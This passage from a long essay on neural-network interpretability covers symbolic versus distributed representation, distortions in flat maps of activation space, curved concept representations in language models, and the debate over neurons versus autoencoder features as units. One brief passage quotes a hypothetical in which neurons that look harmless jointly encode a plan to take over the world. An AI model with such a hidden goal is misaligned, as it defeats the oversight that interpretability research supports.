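Someone who is certain that beliefs exist can reverse the argument of Ramsey and colleagues and conclude that the mind isn't a network like Network A. Ramsey and colleagues expected this response from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who held in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988) that thinking needs symbols with parts, combined much like words in a sentence. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, because the second thought rearranges the parts of the first. A network that only switches on units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" can't tell the two thoughts apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could carry out the operations of a symbol system, as computer chips do, but then the explanation of thinking would still be in terms of symbols.

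Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many connectionists had already tried to give networks structured representations. A simple method uses two units for the person who loves and two for the person who is loved. If John is 10 and Mary is 01, "John loves Mary" is 1001 and "Mary loves John" is 0110. A further layer could mix these four numbers so that no unit belonged to either role, and the mixing would preserve the structure as long as it was reversible. A network can therefore have sentence-like structure even if none of its units corresponds to a word. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point does apply to the drawing, however, because a diagram with boxes for "John", "loves" and "Mary" is ambiguous unless it shows who loves whom.

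The philosopher John Haugeland asked whether distributed representation might be its own kind of representation, alongside sentences and pictures. *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, a summary of his essay, explains that on the standard account these kinds differ in how they relate to what they represent, so a sentence and a picture can have the same content, such as a dog. Haugeland looked for the difference in the contents themselves. For example, "There is a dog on the mat" doesn't specify the dog's posture, while a picture usually has to show it.

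On this approach, distributed representation is a third kind only if it suits some content that the other two don't. A plausible candidate is a skill such as recognising a friend's face, which isn't a picture and is hard to put into words. In *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder allows that definitions based on how items correspond to units may be misguided, and gives Haugeland's proposal as an alternative. If Haugeland is right, a labelled diagram of a skill is a translation, and could leave something out even if every box and arrow were correct.

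### Wiring or movement

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about brains. Barack and Krakauer (2021), in *Two views on the cognitive brain*, contrast two styles of explanation, which they name after the physiologist Charles Sherrington and the physicist John Hopfield. A Sherringtonian explanation describes specific neurons, the connections between them and the signals they pass. A Hopfieldian explanation treats the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a space and describes how that point moves. Barack and Krakauer argue that the Sherringtonian view offers limited means of explaining cognition.

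Even a full wiring map can leave behaviour unexplained. Researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. A wiring map also contains less information than the computational graph of an artificial network, which gives the exact strength of every connection.

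If 1,000 neurons are involved when an animal judges whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, a Sherringtonian would want to know which neurons excite which. A Hopfieldian would treat the 1,000 firing rates as one point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The point starts near the middle, shifts as the evidence comes in and ends up in a "left" or "right" region. Other neurons with different wiring could produce the same movement, which is why, as Barack and Krakauer note, the Hopfieldian view treats the identity of particular neurons as secondary.

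A Hopfieldian still has to draw something, perhaps a path through a space, or even three boxes labelled "undecided", "left" and "right", with an arrow from the first to each of the others. Each box stands for a condition of the whole population, and each arrow for a change over time. So Barack and Krakauer's argument counts against reading boxes and arrows as cells and connections, but leaves other readings open. The Hopfieldian drawing has its own drawback, since it doesn't show which connection to change. He et al. link the Hopfieldian view to representation engineering, in which researchers locate a network's representation of a concept and edit it directly.

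### True at one level

He and colleagues recommend a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. They illustrate it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimals, and follows a procedure, such as starting with the last digits and carrying. At the level of implementation, it is made of gears or silicon chips. A flow chart of the carrying procedure can be correct for both a mechanical register and an electronic one, although its boxes don't correspond to the same physical parts in each, or perhaps to any single part.

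Neural networks allow the same thing. Suppose a network controls the air in a room and has two hidden units. The first holds the temperature plus the humidity, and the second holds the temperature minus the humidity. If the temperature is 3 and the humidity is 2, both on a scale from 0 to 10, the units hold 5 and 1. The heater unit gives both a weight of 0.5, so it receives 3, the temperature. The dehumidifier unit uses weights of 0.5 and −0.5, so it receives 2, the humidity. The network uses all four connections, but it can still be drawn accurately with two arrows, one from "temperature" to "heater" and one from "humidity" to "dehumidifier".

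An experimenter can check the drawing by adding 2 to the first hidden unit and subtracting 2 from the second. This raises the humidity signal to 4 and leaves the temperature signal at 3, but removing either hidden unit would change both signals.

As the controller shows, the parts of a drawing need not match parts of the hardware, so nobody should assume that a box marks a place in the network. But the philosophical arguments don't show that no drawing can be true. Egan makes a similar point about genes. Geneticists can correctly say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, even if the gene's complicated chemical structure has no special role in the laws of biochemistry.

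An appeal to levels does not excuse a wrong diagram either. The counting schema of exclusive-or describes an algorithm, and the network that compares its inputs does not use that algorithm. As He and colleagues point out, accounts at different levels have to be consistent with one another. A "temperature" box that stands for a combination of activations rather than a single unit still has to meet the standard for a how-actually account. In a large network, the combination may work only for some inputs or may slightly disturb other things, in which case the diagram is an approximation of the kind Smolensky described.

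## What is lost when a high-dimensional space is drawn on a page?

In a flat map of activation space, distance on the page stands for distance in that space, so the position of each point matters, unlike the position of a box in a circuit diagram. A layer may have thousands of dimensions and a page has only two, so some distances on the map will usually be wrong. Some of this error is unavoidable in any flat map, and the popular mapping methods add errors of their own.

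### Equal distances

Three points on a page can all be the same distance apart, but four cannot. Any four points on a page include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the side opposite a right angle is at least √2, or about 1.41, times as long as the shorter of the other two sides, and a wider angle makes it longer still. So the largest distance among four points is at least √2 times the smallest. *Geometrical Extrema Suggested by a Lemma of Besicovitch* (Bateman and Erdős, 1951) gives minimum ratios of 1.61 for five points, 1.90 for six and 2 for seven. The best arrangement of seven is a regular hexagon with a point at its centre. For a large number of points, n, the minimum is about 1.05√n.

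A space of k dimensions can contain k + 1 points that are all the same distance apart, so a layer of 100 units can represent 101 concepts that all differ equally from one another. On any flat map of these concepts, the two furthest apart will be at least ten times as far apart as the two closest.

Principal component analysis can't help here, since it relies on points varying more in some directions than in others. The 101 concepts vary equally in 100 perpendicular directions, so the best two components keep only 2% of the variance, the same as any other perpendicular pair. One such pair puts four concepts at the corners of a square and the other 97 on top of each other at its center. A reader would see four unusual concepts and 97 identical ones, although all 101 are equally different from one another.

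Real concepts are rarely spread so evenly, and real maps usually keep more than 2%. The share a map keeps is easy to compute, and readers who aren't told it can't tell whether the map shows nearly everything or almost nothing.

### Why hundreds of dimensions are enough

Distances can be preserved much better in a few hundred dimensions than in two. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), any n points, however many dimensions they started in, can be mapped into about a constant times (log n)/ε² dimensions so that every distance stays correct to within a factor of 1 + ε, apart from a common change of scale. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that some sets of points need about this many dimensions under any map, even one that bends the space. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, showed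 that the number needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of the original dimension, n − 1, and log(2 + ε²n)/ε².

A random map can satisfy the lemma. The map records each point's position along r randomly chosen directions. For any two points, each direction gives an independent estimate of their squared distance, and the map in effect averages the r estimates. The typical error of this average is √(2/r) of the true value. With 800 directions, that is 5%, and the map will almost certainly keep all 50 million distances among 10,000 points within 20% of their true values. With two directions, the typical error is 100%, and about one distance in ten shrinks to less than a third of its true length.

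The chance of a large error falls exponentially as the number of dimensions, r, grows, so r has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points. Going from 10,000 points to 100 million doubles the r needed. But no method, random or not, can always preserve the distances in two dimensions, since even four equally distant points don't fit in a plane.

Averaging also explains why a large space has so many nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.71 on a page and 0.016 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Among 100,000 random directions in the larger space, on average fewer than one of the five billion pairs is more than six degrees from perpendicular. On a page, any three lines include two that are within 60 degrees of each other. Flat drawings of superposition therefore exaggerate the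 overlap between features. The overlap in the three-spoked wheel was 0.5 in size, while a layer of 4,096 units could store 100,000 features with hardly any pairs overlapping by more than 0.1.

### How t-SNE and UMAP make a map

Two popular methods aim to keep neighbours together rather than preserve most distances. The older one, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), turns each point's distances to all other points into scores that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the closest few. The user chooses roughly how many neighbours should count. The program then scatters the points on a page, computes similar scores from their positions there, and moves the points little by little until the two sets of scores match as well as possible. This process heavily penalises separating true neighbours, but placing two unrelated points ten centimetres apart instead of five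 makes almost no difference, so the gaps between clusters on a finished map mean little.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked points apart. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP arguably keeps more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE does. *qSNE*, which introduces a faster version of t-SNE, attributes the differences between the two methods to settings and approximations.

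Both methods adjust what counts as "near" to the local density of points, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this loss of density information among the known faults of such maps, along with exaggerated differences between clusters and paths that don't exist in the data.

### The elephant

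Most of the evidence about these maps comes from biology, where each point is a cell and each dimension is the activity of one gene. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average mismatch was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to sharing at most 14 of the 30 neighbours.

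Chari and Pachter also picked out small groups of cells that were equally distant from one another and measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within each group. This ratio was 4 to 200 times as large on the maps as in the original data. The restriction to two dimensions doesn't account for most of this distortion, because the groups in their mouse embryo data had at most eight cells, and eight equidistant points can be drawn on a plane with a ratio of about 2.25. They also say that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the difficulty, because the figure comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives a sufficient number of dimensions rather than the minimum, and 800 are enough.

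Such errors can change a scientist's conclusion. Chari and Pachter used two programs to merge the same two sets of pancreas cells. Both programs mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but on the UMAP maps one result looked well mixed and the other unmixed. They also tested UMAP on a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled in three dimensions. A perfect map would unroll the sheet, but UMAP scrambled neighbours and, at some settings, broke the sheet into separate pieces.

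In one test, they used a program called Picasso, which forces data into any shape the user chooses, such as an elephant. They scored the elephant and the maps made by t-SNE and UMAP on how well each preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as the other two.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected to the scoring because both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belonged to the same type. The figure was over 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62% for the elephant and for a map of the first two principal components. No method recovered as many as 40% of a cell's true nearest neighbours, so the t-SNE and UMAP maps tend to replace those neighbours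 with other cells of the same type.

The test could have been circular, because biologists had defined the cell types by clustering the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated it on simulated cells whose types they knew, and got the same result. They also found that cell types looked much more separate on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original space. They interpret this as a sign that the original distances are a poor guide to cell types. But a reader who treats the white space on the map as a real gap will also overestimate how distinct the types are.

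The reply refutes the claim that these maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped one, but it does not refute the measurements of distance. Both sides warn against reading quantities off the maps. Chari and Pachter call the maps counter-productive for exploration, while Lause and colleagues recommend them as a source of hypotheses to check in the original data. The second position seems right for networks too, where the check is easy. Someone who sees a cluster of activations on a map can use the full vectors to test whether those points are closer to one another than to the rest.

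### Structures that fit on a page

A flat picture can be almost exact if the structure it shows has few dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. A circle suits a cycle because it puts Sunday next to Monday, which a straight line from Monday to Sunday can't do.

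To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They took an activation, moved its position on the circle to another day, and replaced the rest of it with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. For this task, two dimensions out of thousands carry nearly all the relevant information about the starting day, so a drawing of the circle loses very little.

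The circle alone doesn't show that a model can do the arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday problems right. The flat view of GPT-2's circles also leaves out a third direction, which represents how strongly the concept is present and makes the full shape closer to a cone.

A neural network can represent a one-dimensional quantity in more dimensions than a page has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line contains. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variance. Changing the activations within those six dimensions was enough to change whether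 the model broke the line.

On a straight line, 150 counts would sit too close together to tell apart unless the line were extremely long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise, and it produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, in which the similarity between two counts drops below zero as they move apart and then rises again. They got the same pattern by taking 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them into five dimensions. Flattening the curve further, onto a page, loses more information. In three of its dimensions the curve looks like a helix, and a helix seen from the end is a circle, on which counts a full turn apart fall on the same point.

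A ruler marked from 1 to 150 would avoid this problem and correctly show what the model keeps track of, but not how the model uses the count. One of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, rotates the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. A ruler can't show this rotation because the numbers on it can only be stretched or shifted.

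The next step of the same computation can be drawn on a page. For lines with fewer than 40 characters left, two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the model's representation of the number of characters remaining. A plot of those two dimensions also shows why the model uses several heads. Each head's output lies almost on a line, and one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The sum of the outputs forms an evenly spaced curve on which 5 and 17 are far apart.

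### Straight arrows and curved paths

People often draw a concept as a straight arrow through activation space, and many methods for steering a model push its activations along such an arrow. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, shows how this can fail. Goodfire trained a small network on images of a car in a valley to predict the next image from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. The network's internal vectors for different car positions lie along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

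When the researchers moved the internal vector along the string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, it left the string and passed through regions where the image became garbled. Some lines met the string again elsewhere, and the car jumped to that place. An arrow labelled "further right" would have been roughly accurate only for short steps.

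The weekday circle has the same problem. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Friday is 0.22 of a radius from the centre, far from every day. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along such a line produced words that weren't days. Moving them around the circle shifted the model's answer from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday.

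A curve can also suggest more structure than the evidence supports. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle recorded continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

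When the day was uncertain, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", Llama's activation moved inwards from one of the two days, not around the circle between them. When Gupta and colleagues steered the model in an early layer, its output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The output moved smoothly from one day to the next only when they steered in a layer close to the end. Seven dots are therefore a better drawing of Llama's weekdays than a ring, because a ring implies in-between values that the model doesn't seem to have.

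Weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues haven't yet tested continuous concepts such as colour. The car's position, however, is continuous, and points along its curve did produce images of the car at positions in between.

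## What should one box in the diagram stand for?

Before drawing any arrows in a circuit diagram, someone has to decide what a box stands for. A flat map of activation space doesn't require this choice, since each dot is one input. Since 2020 many researchers have switched from using single neurons as the units to using features learned by a second network, and some have recently switched back.

### Neurons as boxes

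In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used the neurons of InceptionV1 as boxes and the weights between them as arrows. For example, they traced how detectors for eyes, a snout, fur and a tongue combine into a detector for a dog's head.

It is reasonable to treat neurons as real parts of a network, because functions such as ReLU act on each one separately. Suppose two neurons have totals of 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. Measured along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the original point has coordinates 0 and −1.41. Applying ReLU to those gives 0 and 0, which is a different point, so the result depends on which axes are used. The running vector that a transformer keeps for each token has no special axes. An engineer could rotate the vector's axes, adjust the weights that read and write it to match, and get the same outputs.

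Neurons came to look like a poor choice of box because they can be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several features. Elhage and colleagues linked polysemanticity to superposition, and people began to use the two terms almost interchangeably. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about what neurons respond to, from superposition, one possible explanation for it. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For instance, two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular and don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features.

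Sometimes a unit seems to have unrelated meanings because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical observer puzzled by a unit that responds both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Anyone who knows about entropy, a measure of disorder that rises in both cases, would see a single meaning.

### Features learned by a second network

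If a network stores features in superposition, researchers have to separate them before they can draw them. Since 2023 the main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It takes a layer's activation vector x and computes a strength f for each of the m dictionary entries, using a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU. Each entry also has a direction of length 1. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x′, its reconstruction of x. In the standard version, training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

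‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between x and x′ is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once. The researcher sets its weight, λ. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The researcher also chooses m, which affects how finely the autoencoder divides a concept. Suppose a layer represents poodles at (0.8, 0.6) and terriers at (0.6, 0.8). The table compares three ways of covering both with λ = 0.1 and ignores the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes.

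| Dictionary entries for dogs | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total cost per dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.119 |
| "dog", "poodle-like", "terrier-like" | 0 | 1.13 | 0.113 |
| "poodle", "terrier" | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |

A small dictionary will probably have just one entry for dogs. Merging the breeds adds only 0.02 to the error, whereas leaving out cars might add 1, so the spare entry is used for cars. Once the dictionary is large enough, separate entries for poodles and terriers give the lowest loss. Researchers call this feature splitting. The penalty is also lower for separate breed entries than for a general "dog" entry with adjustments, although the general entry shows what the breeds have in common.

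The formula doesn't refer to what later layers do with the activations, so an autoencoder could split "dog" in two even if the rest of the network treated all dogs alike. When one diagram shows two boxes where another shows one, the reason may be the size of the dictionary. Methods that divide up a network's weights instead of its activations may avoid this problem, and *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* reports no sign of splitting in one such method.

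Autoencoders can find features that a neuron-by-neuron search misses. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the early layers of a network that Olah and colleagues had studied closely. The neurons there include curve detectors for many orientations, but not all. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors for the missing orientations, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. A curve angled between two neurons' preferred orientations could partly excite both, and their joint activity would then indicate its angle, so the additional detectors needn't mean that the network packs unrelated features together.

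Language models proved harder. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview, different teams got different results from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Autoencoders can also produce features that people can label from networks with random weights, so a good label alone doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

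### The case for going back to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers may not have needed autoencoders. He describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis. In it, he withdraws some of the field's best-known evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped produce.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer 4e, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked again at the pictures that excite it and decided that it detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train excite it too, while round shapes inhibit it. The neuron ignores a dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque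 after all*. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different objects. The 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization* came close to this idea, noting that when neurons in layer 4e react to multiple concepts, these are "usually still visually similar".

The V shape is a better label than "cats and cars" because it predicts the neuron's responses to objects nobody had mentioned before, but it is probably incomplete. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite the neuron included furry legs, and fur would not help excite a pure V detector. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. Someone drawing this neuron would have to choose between a short label and one that also covers the fur.

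Cammarata also withdrew the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. He and Olah had thought that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. But Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination", which is a serious problem for an interpretation that depends on later neurons recovering the feature. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Superposition has therefore lost its original example in a real network, although other evidence for it exists.

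In place of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of seemingly random characters from web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

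A label based on such a history can be accurate but long. The explanation may also be too easy to apply, because a patient observer can find a link between almost any two things. A proposed link becomes convincing when someone can use it to predict which new inputs will excite the neuron.

### Retrained networks and an audit

The people who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

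He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for broader concepts. They were no harder to name, though they should have been if small networks packed unrelated concepts together. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one might have several for particular kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, except that the size of the network, rather than the size of a researcher's dictionary, determines how specific the concepts are.

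The size experiment is strong evidence against the claim that networks short of space always pack unrelated features together. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, when short of space, could also merge features that tend to occur together. And making one network legible by changing its design doesn't show that networks with other designs are legible.

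Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model made by Alibaba. In many recent models, a neuron passes one weighted sum through a smooth relative of ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles and counts them separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones; about 7% have two related jobs; and 2–4% aren't yet understood.

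The audit counts each pole of a neuron separately, so a neuron with a different clear job at each pole counts as two successes. A diagram needs two boxes for such a neuron, or one box with two labels. If 90% of poles have a single job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single job at each pole.

Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how closely related two things must be to count as one job, and on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also missed some connections because it looked only at earlier text. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". In small samples restricted to strong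 activations, Cammarata finds about 97% of cases free of arbitrary mixing, but says that any single score is only a rough guide.

The 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI in 2023, though many people compared them. That project used a different model, GPT-2 XL, with older tools and another standard. Hindustan Times gives a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, took a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Since the model hadn't changed, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

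### The objections

An OpenAI employee said the essay might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagreed, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*). He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

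Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. In this deliberately absurd example, the labels "pointed objects" and "socks" could both be correct without revealing the plan.

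Older evidence also counts against using neurons as units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were less complete and harder for people to interpret when they used neurons than when they used the principal components of its activations. Cammarata's results suggest that whether neurons are good units may depend on the architecture, so AlexNet is a poor guide to current models, but the finding is still evidence against the claim that neurons are the right units for neural networks in general.

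### What a neuron's label can predict

In a companion paper published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many blocks of neurons (the experts) for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either one mode, meaning one kind of computational role, or one that matters far more than the rest, though they concede that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

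Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

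These tests answer part of Nanda's complaint, because a loose label wouldn't predict this well. But 95% accuracy is less impressive when the event is rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so about five out of six of its picks would be mistakes.

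The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed may also matter more in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to find what share of neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the larger model needs a larger diagram. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, 7.8% of the expert neurons is 320 per layer for a single token. Two layers with 320 boxes each have 102,400 possible arrows between them.

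What a neuron adds to the running vector can be easier to name than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John, so a box with that description would have left out what the neuron does.

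Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This can be consistent with Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), which describes neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to multiple features in a way that depends on the context. A neuron may do one thing at a time but different things on different occasions. If so, an attribution graph can give the neuron one label because it describes a single input, but a diagram meant for all inputs can't.

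Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. If this holds widely, someone drawing a circuit has less reason to use an autoencoder and accept the errors it introduces. Sparsity doesn't show that neurons are the right boxes for everything, though, because it measures how many boxes a diagram needs, and a few boxes can still be hard to understand.

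### Superposition between the neurons

Even if superposition is real, most neurons may still be readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running vector for each token, but not in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. These are the ordinary units described so far. They sit in their own block in each layer, read from the running vector, and add their results to it. Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

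One reason is noise. Suppose 100 active features are stored in random directions across 4,096 dimensions, and a feature at full strength reads 1. A feature that should read 0 would typically be off by about 0.16, and among 100,000 inactive features, about six would read above 0.6. If each neuron also helped compute many features, each layer would add new errors to those it received.

Circuits can, in principle, share neurons. The construction in *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* approximately runs many small circuits on the same neurons of one larger network, provided only a few circuits are in use at once. But the noise has to stay smaller than the signal, which restricts what the network can compute. Linsefors thinks the extra machinery needed to correct the errors is probably not worth adding.

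Linsefors also argues that the running vector needs compression much more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 XL, for example, all 307,200 neurons write to a vector with only 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. Linsefors's last reason comes from a method that splits a network's weights into simpler components. The method found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than neurons, whereas superposition would lead one to expect more.

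Research at MIT supports the first half of Linsefors's view. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes how Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of four families of language models. These layers compare the running vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The stored vectors overlapped, and some overlap was inevitable because tens of thousands of tokens had to share a few thousand perpendicular directions. Leaving out the rare tokens would have reduced the overlap, but all the tokens, including rare ones, had usable vectors.

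If Linsefors is right, the boxes in a diagram can be neurons, but it is hard to decide which arrows to draw. A neuron influences a later one by writing along one direction in the running vector, while the later neuron reads along another. In 1,600 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in absolute value, so almost every neuron slightly influences almost every later one. Someone drawing the network has to decide which of these influences are part of the computation and which are interference.

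### From named neurons to a drawing

Even if every neuron had an accurate label, the labels wouldn't be enough to work out what the network computes. The exclusive-or network that counts its inputs has one unit for "how many are on" and another for "both on", and it outputs the first minus twice the second. Changing the second unit's weight from −2 to −1 leaves both units and their labels unchanged, but the network now outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is ordinary "or". A weight of 0 on the first unit and 1 on the second gives "and".

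| Weights on the two hidden units | Output for (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | exclusive-or |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | or |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | and |

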